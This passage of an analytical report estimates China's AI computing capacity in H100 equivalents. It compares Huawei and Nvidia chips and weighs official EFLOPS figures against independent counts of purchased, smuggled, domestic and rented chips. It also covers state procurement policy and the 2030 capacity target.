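That percentage can seem hard to square with 1.5 million chips. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, so Huawei's count is a quarter of Nvidia's. But the average Huawei chip is worth about 0.6 H100e and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9:

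**Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.59 ≈ 0.88 million H100e**

**Nvidia: 5.9 million × 3.9 ≈ 23 million H100e**

A count of chips can also make China's position look worse than it is, because a 41% share of shipments isn't necessarily a 41% share of computing power. Many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could legally buy in 2025 were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules. An H20 has about a sixth of the processing speed of an H100. If all 2.2 million Nvidia chips in IDC's count had been H20s, they would equal about 370,000 H100e, less than Huawei's 812,000 chips. IDC's reported totals don't break down the Nvidia chips by model, though, and the H20 is better at inference than its speed suggests because it has fast memory.

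The comparison also depends on the number format. A B300 is worth 3.8 H100e partly because it can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) therefore gives a range for America's advantage in chips made in 2026, from 21 to 49 times, assuming no exports or smuggling.

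### Many weak chips in one system

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system uses 384 Ascend 910Cs and fills 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system fits 72 faster chips in one. One drawback is that CloudMatrix needs more power for the same amount of computing. According to IFP, Nvidia's best Blackwell systems deliver 2.5 times as much performance per watt, while ChinaTalk's comparison puts the difference at twofold.

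Huawei's CloudMatrix also needs more networking equipment than Nvidia's system. Nvidia can use copper cables inside its rack, but Huawei needs optical links between its racks, which require extra switches and optical modules that take up space, use power and sometimes break. Each chip in the CloudMatrix can send 0.4 terabytes a second to the others, compared with 0.9 in Nvidia's system.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and is supposed to connect 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system, so data going from one end to the other pass through links that many chips share. The advertised speed of 1 terabyte a second per chip is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

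This arrangement suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store, and the messages between chips are tiny. For other work, programmers have to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, which requires better software than Huawei now has. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but says the company hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge the SuperPoD.

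More chips also mean more failures. Matching the 16-bit performance of 10,000 Nvidia B300s takes about 33,000 Huawei 910Cs. If every chip failed once a year, the Nvidia cluster would lose a chip about every 53 minutes and the Huawei cluster about every 16 minutes. This assumes the chips are equally reliable, but IFP says Huawei's are less reliable.

Larger systems don't increase the supply of chips. Epoch AI expects 320,000 of the 950DT chips in 2026, which would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 of its racks.

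### The 100,000-card cluster

In August 2026 the NDRC announced that China's first fully domestic AI cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards was in operation, according to the state broadcaster's report *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (央视新闻, 2026). The cluster is the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, which the computer maker Sugon had unveiled a month earlier.

A very large machine almost certainly exists. *Small build, massive computing*, in the state newspaper Global Times, describes a visit to the machine room. Sugon's chief designer told the paper's reporter that the room holds 1,500 tons of hardware and more than 1,600 kilometres of cable in 2,000 square metres. Zhang (2026), in *China launches domestically developed 100,000-card AI computing cluster*, says Sugon built the machine with 100,000 cards. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10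 frontier research applications*, describe it more loosely as "capable of supporting" that number.

Only Sugon's own statements support the claim that the cluster is fully domestic. Its announcement, in 中华网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), lists "Hygon and other domestic chips" along with Sugon's own network and storage, but not the factories that made the processor dies or the memory. Huawei's 910C was also designed in China, but it contained Taiwanese and Korean parts. A visit to the machine room wouldn't be enough to tell whether the cluster also contains foreign parts, though a teardown could show this.

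The number of cards also probably overstates the cluster's speed. An engineer on the project told the broadcaster that one second of its peak output equals 200 years of calculation by all of humanity. If each of 8 billion people does one calculation a second, that is about 50 EFLOPS, or 500 trillion operations a second per card. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, each card would be equal to about half an H100, and the whole cluster to about 50,000 H100e. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be about half that.

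Much of the machine's work is conventional science. It handles both the 64-bit numbers that physical simulations need and the shorter ones that suit AI, and Sugon's main examples are protein folding, molecular dynamics and turbulence. By July, more than 70 applications had run on 10,000 cards, a tenth of the machine. These reports give no example of a leading language model trained on all 100,000 cards.

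The cloud company JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads may provide a more commercial test. They plan to build their own cluster of 100,000 domestic chips to train and run AI models, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026).

### How the state creates demand

The government influences which chips buyers choose. The draft plan that Bloomberg described sets an 80% minimum for domestic technology, which covers AI chips and would largely shut out Nvidia and its American rival AMD.

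It isn't clear what the 80% measures. If it is a share of chips and the other 20% are Nvidia H200s, domestic chips would supply less than 80% of a data centre's computing power, or about two-thirds if they are Ascend 950s. If it is a share of spending, the result would be different again.

Security reviews are a second way to steer buyers toward domestic chips. In May 2026 a Chinese technology-security agency approved nine types of domestic AI chip, including chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, which makes them easier to sell to sectors with strict security requirements. The provincial power discounts for centres with domestic chips also encourage buyers to choose them.

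China has also restricted foreign chips directly. In 2025 regulators banned purchases of two slowed-down Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, and IFP says China already limited the use of American AI chips in critical infrastructure. After Washington allowed sales of the faster H200 in December 2025, Chinese companies waited months for Beijing's permission to order it, which was granted only for certain institutions and uses. Shipments had not begun when Bloomberg reported on the draft plan in June.

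Analysts disagree about why China would turn away chips when it is short of them. McGuire thought its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Bloomberg took the delay with the H200 as a sign of growing confidence in domestic hardware. Feith sees several possible reasons, including that China may want to make its developers use Huawei chips and that some of them may already be getting better chips by other routes. A ban can serve as both a negotiating tactic and industrial policy until a better offer arrives.

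### Faster learning or slower models

The case for these rules is that chipmakers improve when customers use their chips. AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and find faults, which Nvidia fixes in its software or its next design. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei. These developers have a strong incentive to get more from scarce chips, and may be more willing than closed American companies to share details of their models. Steady orders also give factories practice, which tends to raise yields, and give investors a reason to pay for new production lines.

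Guaranteed demand does little for current output, however, because Huawei doesn't lack customers. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised the prices of current and coming AI chips by 20–50% as memory costs have risen. The price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, according to TrendForce. A rule requiring people to buy the chips can still change who uses them and for what, and reassure investors that demand will last once memory is plentiful.

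Chinese AI developers bear much of the burden. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. At that rate, a training run that takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s would take about 48 days on 10,000 910Cs, assuming no software crashes.

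Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. This is partly because Huawei made few chips for most of that period, but Epoch AI reports that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A quota that applied mainly to inference would therefore burden developers less than one that also covered training. It would also give Huawei less practice with large training runs, where its software most needs to improve.

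## How much computing capacity China has

At the end of 2025, the AI chips inside China probably totaled between 1.6 and 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Chinese companies may have rented about another million abroad. There is no exact count because the government publishes a national total without listing what it includes, and outside analysts have to estimate the total from company accounts, court cases and guesses about rented chips.

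### The official count

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. Xinhua (2026), reporting on a government press conference, gives the number format as FP16. At the H100's speed in that format, the official figure converts to:

**2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 2.2 million H100e**

Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed, which analysts usually use to define an H100e, would wrongly give half that.

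The announcement doesn't specify which facilities count as intelligent computing. According to CAICT, the three official categories are intelligent computing, general-purpose computing and supercomputing. Some machines fit more than one. The Sugon cluster in Zhengzhou, for example, runs both physical simulations and AI models.

The count probably covers operating data centres. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports that MIIT's deputy minister gave the June 2025 figure, 788 EFLOPS, alongside 10.85 million standard racks in "in-use" computing centres. Provinces seem to count the same way. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 65.5 EFLOPS of intelligent computing from a survey that found 284 operating data centres. Such a count would leave out chips in warehouses but include idle chips in working centres. Including idle chips matters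 because CAICT found that some AI computing centres are much busier than others, especially among those that local governments built.

Officials have also given two different totals for June 2026:

| | MIIT | Data officials |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | – |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1,590 EFLOPS |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | about 2,400 EFLOPS |

Internet Info Agency (2026) attributes the 2,400 figure to Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development. He also said that the eight computing hubs hold nearly 90% of the total. Both series have the same figure for December 2025, so they must have counted new capacity differently over the next six months. The gap is about 215 EFLOPS, or more than 200,000 H100e.

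China had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips or more, according to Xinhua's account of the National Data Administration's annual report for 2025. Those clusters would hold at least 420,000 chips. That many chips would provide about a fifth of the December total if each were as fast as a Huawei 910C. The real share is higher if some clusters are much larger than the minimum, but much of the capacity is probably in smaller installations.

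### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies bought, smuggled, made or rented by the end of 2025. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, gets 2.8 million H100e:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
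| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and disclose their sales. Nearly half of it comes from 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents, although Zakaria thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at inference.

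Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-made total, with 600,000 of its 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910Cs. Alibaba's T-Head is second with 70,500 H100e. These totals use the makers' advertised speeds, which Zakaria warns Chinese chips may not reach.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. In Zakaria's figures, Huawei leads only in legal sales, with about 701,000 H100e to Nvidia's 441,000. If nearly all the smuggled chips are Nvidia's, as the known cases suggest, Nvidia is still ahead overall.

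The count leaves out chips older than Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, and chips from a few small Chinese makers. It still counts chips that have burned out, which partly offsets these omissions.

The range for the total is probably too wide. Zakaria's low end is roughly the sum of the four low ends, and his high end is the sum of the four high ends. But it is very unlikely that all four estimates are far too high, or far too low, at once. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% range of about 2.2–3.9 million. They may not be fully independent, though. For example, a company that can't rent chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy smuggled ones.

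### How many smuggled chips

The best-documented estimate of smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), has a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI makes a separate estimate of smuggling at each step.

For diversion, the researchers added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists reported in 2024 and 2025. The total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000.

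The researchers then lowered the list's total because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China, and raised it because some smugglers don't get caught. Their median assumption is that investigators have detected 25% of the traffic, so they count four smuggled chips for each confirmed one. They based this rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can often trace earlier shipments.

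The detection rate is also the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI allows for a rate between 10% and 80%, and with the same detected cases, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

To estimate resales, the researchers multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops that claimed to have banned chips. For example, 75 vendors each selling 2,000 chips a year would sell 150,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the trade and that buyers arrange the remaining imports themselves, which would bring the total in this example to about 183,000.

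| | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion side | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale side | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| **Combined** | **660,000** | **290,000–1.6 million** |

The combined estimate gives more weight to the diversion side, where the evidence includes indictments with specific quantities. Its range is narrower than either of the other two because an overestimate on one side can offset an underestimate on the other. A range this narrow is fully justified only if the errors are unrelated, but both sides use some of the same cases and news reports, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

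Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both drew on a 2024 estimate from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The agreement between the three is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI has a higher total than ChinaTalk mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after a single new case, Supermicro, became public.

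Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. One would expect this gap if exporters hid shipments from Malaysian customs and importers declared them in China, where selling these chips is not a crime. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

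But the gap in the trade data can't confirm the 660,000 figure, because the two countries may classify or value goods differently and not every server contains AI chips. Epoch AI's list of cases may already include some of these chips, since Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia. The trade data do make the low end of the range harder to believe, because chips from this one route would make up most of that number.

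### Chips rented abroad

Remote access, which means renting chips in another country through a cloud service, is the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. Zakaria listed clusters that Chinese companies are known to use, mostly in Southeast Asia, gave each a range of possible sizes, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported clusters. The biggest unknown is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle and ByteDance developed together. Zakaria also asked the four main American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

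Chinese companies can probably use this capacity for large training runs. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use it this way because of the delay between China and the data centres, but the chips in Johor can all be in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing only has to send them a job and collect the result. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

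The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's total computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. By ChinaTalk's count, they already provided 36% at the end of 2025. The two estimates are closer in absolute amounts than in percentages. If China had 2.2 million H100e at home, a quarter of the total would mean about 730,000 rented abroad, which is within ChinaTalk's range. New American rules on remote access took effect in November 2026 and could reduce both figures.

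Rented capacity in US data centres may also add to China's supply. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising that supply by over 60%. This is an estimate of what is possible, and the actual increase may be smaller. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders.

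A customer can lose access to rented chips when a contract ends or a law changes, and the provider can then rent the same chips to someone else. Totals of computing capacity don't reflect this difference between rented and owned chips.

### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino tried the opposite approach. He estimated how much work China's AI services do and then how many chips the country must have to do it. His answer was also about 2.8 million H100e, and he and Zakaria did not compare figures until both had finished. The calculation has four steps:

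1. **Chips busy with inference.** Chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100e running at any moment.
2. **Chips installed for inference.** Demand drops at night, and operators keep spare chips for busy periods. Corvino assumes that 55% of these chips are working at any moment, so there must be about 431,000.
3. **Chips for training.** Chinese developers use 298 million H100e-hours a year for training and research. Each training chip runs for about four months of the year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, which requires 128,000 chips.
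4. **The whole stock.** These two groups come to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at a given moment, and divides by 20% to get 2.8 million.

The last step does most of the work. At 10% the answer is 5.6 million, and at 30% it is 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs. If 20% is the share of chips in use at a given moment, Corvino should divide it into the chips that are actually running: 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. That gives:

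**(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e**

His 10–30% range would then be 0.9 to 2.7 million. His figure of 2.8 million could still be right if 80% of China's chips are in transit, in storage, in reserve or not yet connected. Some certainly are, but it is hard to believe that so many are when developers are short of chips and Huawei is raising its prices.

Corvino says that his estimate of the workload is uncertain too. The largest inference category is business use, at 50,000 H100e. He started from OpenAI's report that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, these customers need at least 41,000 H100e. He then added guesses for the other American companies, which make up about two-thirds of the American total, and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones.

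Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for another 45,000, the estimate he trusts least. His figure for casual chatbot users looks too low. He assumes 300 million users at 1,000 tokens a day each, which would require about 16,000 H100e at the same conversion rate, but he allows only about 1,000 H100e. That would be enough only if casual questions go to much lighter models.

He based the training estimate on the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised that figure by half because he thinks Chinese developers understate their use, then estimated how many such runs the other laboratories do. A few large unreported runs would change the result, though much less than the 20% assumption does.

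Corvino's method gives only weak support to Zakaria's count. Its range of 1.9 to 5.6 million would have overlapped with almost any plausible figure, and removing the double counting lowers its central estimate to half of Zakaria's.

### Do the figures agree?

At first sight the official 2.2 million H100e and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million look like two rough measurements of the same thing. But the official figure is for June 2026 and presumably covers only data centres in China, while ChinaTalk's is for the end of 2025 and includes chips abroad. Matching the dates and leaving out remote access gives a fairer comparison:

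| Chips in China, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Official figure (1,590 EFLOPS) | 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, without remote access | 1.8 million |
| Epoch AI, implied by its smuggling estimate | about 1.9 million |

The last row is an inference. Epoch AI says that about 300,000 H100e would be a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Adding the 660,000 smuggled gives about 1.9 million.

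ChinaTalk and Epoch AI use 8-bit speeds and the official figure uses 16-bit speeds, but this makes little difference to the comparison because most of these chips, like the H100, are twice as fast in 8-bit. An A100, for example, counts as a little under a third of an H100 in either format.

What each count covers probably matters more. ChinaTalk counts chips when a company buys them, while the official figure probably includes only those running in a data centre. That alone could explain a gap of 200,000. The official figure may also include older chips that ChinaTalk leaves out, which would narrow the gap.

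It isn't clear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's count of legal imports and domestic chips adds up to less than 1.4 million H100e, so either the government counts some smuggled chips or one of the estimates is wrong. An operator has no obvious legal reason to hide smuggled chips from Chinese officials, but may not want them on a list that could leak to American investigators.

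The three figures are close enough to make the rough size of the stock credible. The official growth rate is less credible, because the reported increase of 802 EFLOPS, or about 810,000 H100e, in the second half of 2025 is large compared with the estimated supply of chips. The 1.65 million domestic chips that Chinese companies shipped in the whole year would come to only about 800,000 H100e, even if all of Huawei's were 910Cs. Smuggling added 312,000 to 480,000 over the year, and legal sales of H20s largely stopped in April.

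The June 2025 figure also looks low. IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent computing at 725 EFLOPS in 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025. If both counts are right, China added only about 60 EFLOPS in the first half of 2025, even though Huawei was shipping in volume and companies were still buying H20s. More likely, the government's June count left out many data centres that were included by December. If so, the 177% growth rate partly reflects better counting.

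Counting individual sites is another way to check the official total, but it captures only part of China's capacity. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the verified Chinese systems in Epoch AI's data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Data from a single site can still be used to estimate how much electricity the total would require. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, 2.2 million H100e would need about 4.6 gigawatts. Data services in the city of Ulanqab alone drew an average of about 0.9 gigawatts in early 2026, so the official total is physically plausible.

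### Beside the rest of the world

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 1.8 million in China would be about 9% of that, or 14% with rented chips included. Epoch AI also traced AI chips through customs and production records and got a similar result, finding that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there.

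The world total counts shipments from the major chip designers (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*), so it includes chips that are no longer running and leaves out small makers. These limitations are unlikely to change China's share very much.

The comparison is also going out of date quickly because chip sales are growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. These chips equal 2 million H100e, nearly as much as China's entire official stock in June.

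### The target for 2030

MIIT's plan for the sector targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030. The plan doesn't state a number format, but its figure for 2025 is the same 1,590 EFLOPS that the National Data Administration gives in FP16, so the target is almost certainly in FP16 too. In that format, the target equals about 9.9 million H100e, less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make in 2026.

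Capacity has to grow by about 40% a year from June 2026 to reach the target:

**(9,800 ÷ 2,185)^(1 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 1.40**

At the latest official growth rate of 177% a year, China would reach the target around the end of 2027. That percentage is misleading, however, because the stock started small. By MIIT's count, China added 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. If it kept adding that much every six months, it would have about 7,500 EFLOPS at the end of 2030, well short of the target. By the data officials' count, it added 810 EFLOPS, and at that pace it would have about 9,700, almost exactly the target.

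So the plan requires China to maintain its present pace of building or raise it by about 40%, depending on whose figures are right. It does not require capacity to keep growing at close to its recent percentage rate.

The target is also roughly in line with the planned spending. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Huawei site at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. At that price, the plan's new capacity of about 8.3 million H100e would cost $655 billion. ChinaTalk's comparison of Chinese and American building costs implies a price closer to $43,000 per H100e, for a total of about $360 billion. The NDRC's expected investment of 4 trillion yuan, or $589 billion, falls between these two totals.

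MIIT's investment figure is harder to reconcile with the target. The ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over five years, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five, yet it expects to add about five times the computing capacity China had at the end of 2025. Spending would have to shift from telephone networks to data centres, or chips would have to become much cheaper. The plan's notes show that the 3.8 trillion includes investment by larger internet companies, so their exclusion can't explain why it is lower than the NDRC's 4 trillion.

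China may well overshoot MIIT's target. Official capacity at the end of 2025 was fifteen times the 2023 action plan's target, although a change in number format may explain some of the difference. Officials have good reason to set a target they can be sure of meeting. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes, Huawei's output in 2030 alone could exceed the total stock MIIT is aiming for. The target is achievable without growth that fast. It requires an average of about 1.7 million new H100e a year, roughly twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

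## Who holds the capacity and what it lets them do

Countries, companies and sites hold very unequal shares of the world's AI chips. A country can have many chips without any of its companies having enough to compete with the leaders, and a company can have many chips but spread them across sites, which makes them less useful for training.

### Shares by country

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPU chips. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese owners together held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American companies, and finds that their share has fallen.

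The true Chinese share is probably higher, because Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of China's total and includes no Chinese chip designer except Huawei. In Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk, legal imports and Huawei chips come to about 1.16 million H100e, or 6% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Smuggled chips and other Chinese brands raise that to 9%. Including them would barely change the American share, because only the missing Chinese brands would add to the world total, by about 1%. The smuggled chips are presumably already in Epoch AI's "Other" category, which covers chips it can't assign to a major owner.

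Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not the developer that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so most of it is listed under companies like Microsoft and Google. Any chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Malaysia would likewise count as American.

Governments can sometimes reach data centres abroad through the companies that operate them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. Of these projects, American companies operated 18%, with 48% of the total value, and Chinese companies operated 8%, with 5% of the value. The Chinese figures are probably too low, because public information about projects in China is scarce and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of all projects.

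### Telecoms companies, internet companies and local governments

Epoch AI treats all Chinese buyers as one group, so its data can't show which of them hold the chips. The companies' own figures are hard to compare because they measure different things:

| Company | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | over 7 gigawatts | AI data centres under contract |
| Alibaba | over $53 billion | Planned AI investment over three years |
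| ByteDance | 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) | Spending on Nvidia chips in 2025 |

The 7 gigawatts that China Daily reports for China Mobile almost certainly doesn't refer to working data centres, though it would be by far the largest figure if it did. At 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, the rate at the Huawei site in Horinger, 7 gigawatts would run about 3.3 million H100e, 50% more than the official national total. Most of the 7 gigawatts is probably space and power that China Mobile has yet to build or fill. Some of the chips may also belong to tenants who rent only the building, power and network.

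The figure for Alibaba comes from *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), a statement to a US congressional committee by a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Chan points out that Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

ByteDance planned to buy another 100 billion yuan of Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Its total capital spending may reach $70 billion, with a larger share going to domestic chips, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance's Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*. If that is one year's budget, ByteDance alone would outspend the state-led network in the draft plan Bloomberg reported, which averages $59 billion a year.

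Tencent has been slightly behind the other two, according to Fortune (2026). Its advantage is WeChat, a messaging service with more than a billion users. Tencent added an AI assistant to WeChat in March.

Local governments have many computing centres, but they probably hold far fewer of the best chips than companies like ByteDance. Reuters reviewed procurement documents that recorded 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in 2024. ByteDance spent more than three times that on Nvidia chips in 2025.

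GMT8 Press puts spending by Chinese cloud providers at around $105 billion in 2026, close to the $118 billion a year that the NDRC expects for computing networks as a whole. The two figures overlap, and the first may include state telecoms companies, which also sell cloud services. On these figures, internet companies still appear to pay for a large part of China's build-out. The telecoms companies are strong in sites, power and fibre, while the internet companies have more of the chips, the leading models and the customers.

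### State control and small firms' access

The state's control over the network depends partly on what it can do with chips it doesn't own. Officials can see most of China's AI capacity on the monitoring platform, but customers can order only a small part of it through the national platform. Operators have not agreed to let a single authority schedule their chips.

Small firms benefit from vouchers, shared platforms and the new computing "supermarkets", mainly because they no longer have to find or buy their own chips. Most will not soon rival Alibaba, however. A firm that rented 64 H100s and used them at 40% of peak speed would need about 12 years to do 10^25 operations. Access on this scale is useful for fine-tuning a model or building a product on one.

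Access to computing can widen while state control increases. A start-up may get chips it could not otherwise afford from a platform that also gives officials a record of who used them and for how long. The state would gain much more power if it could decide whose jobs run first when chips are scarce.

The position of private companies is the least clear. The official figures for connected capacity don't separate state owners from private ones. About 73% of official capacity was connected to the monitoring and dispatch platform in March, so if private companies own more than about a quarter of the total, officials must be able to see some of their chips. It is unclear whether Alibaba or ByteDance has to accept jobs from the platform, or whether the government could take over chips that a private customer had already booked.

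### Sites big enough for a leading training run

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute went into training some leading models. The last column shows how long each training run would take at the Horinger site, which has about 81,000 H100e, at 40% utilisation:

| Model | Developer | Operations | Capability score | Days at Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 7 |
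| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Moonshot, China | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 24 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | 179 |

Qwen3-Max had the largest training run of any Chinese model in these estimates, but it used less compute than GPT-4 did two years earlier. Epoch AI marks the figures for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The data end in December 2025, so they don't cover newer Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

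China has enough sites for training runs the size of Qwen3-Max's. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could have trained that model in about 43 days, and China had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips or more at the end of 2025, though many have slower chips. A run the size of Grok 4's would be much harder, since it would occupy the Horinger site for half a year even if everything went well. The 40% assumption is also generous for Huawei chips, on which DeepSeek failed to complete a training run. Chan notes that American data centres are reaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips each.

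Chinese companies can train large models outside China. The Carnegie Endowment believes that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models mainly in Southeast Asia. If so, their success is better evidence of their ability to rent chips than of the national network's capabilities.

### What a developer does with more chips

Laboratories use much of their compute for experiments. Researchers try new methods or data mixes on small models, and use only a few of these ideas in large ones. A laboratory with 160,000 chips can test 16 ideas at once on 10,000 chips each, while one with 10,000 has to test them one after another. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that compute shortages leave researchers in China less free to test new ideas. This, along with salaries about an eighth of American ones, makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to attract people who already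 work in the United States.

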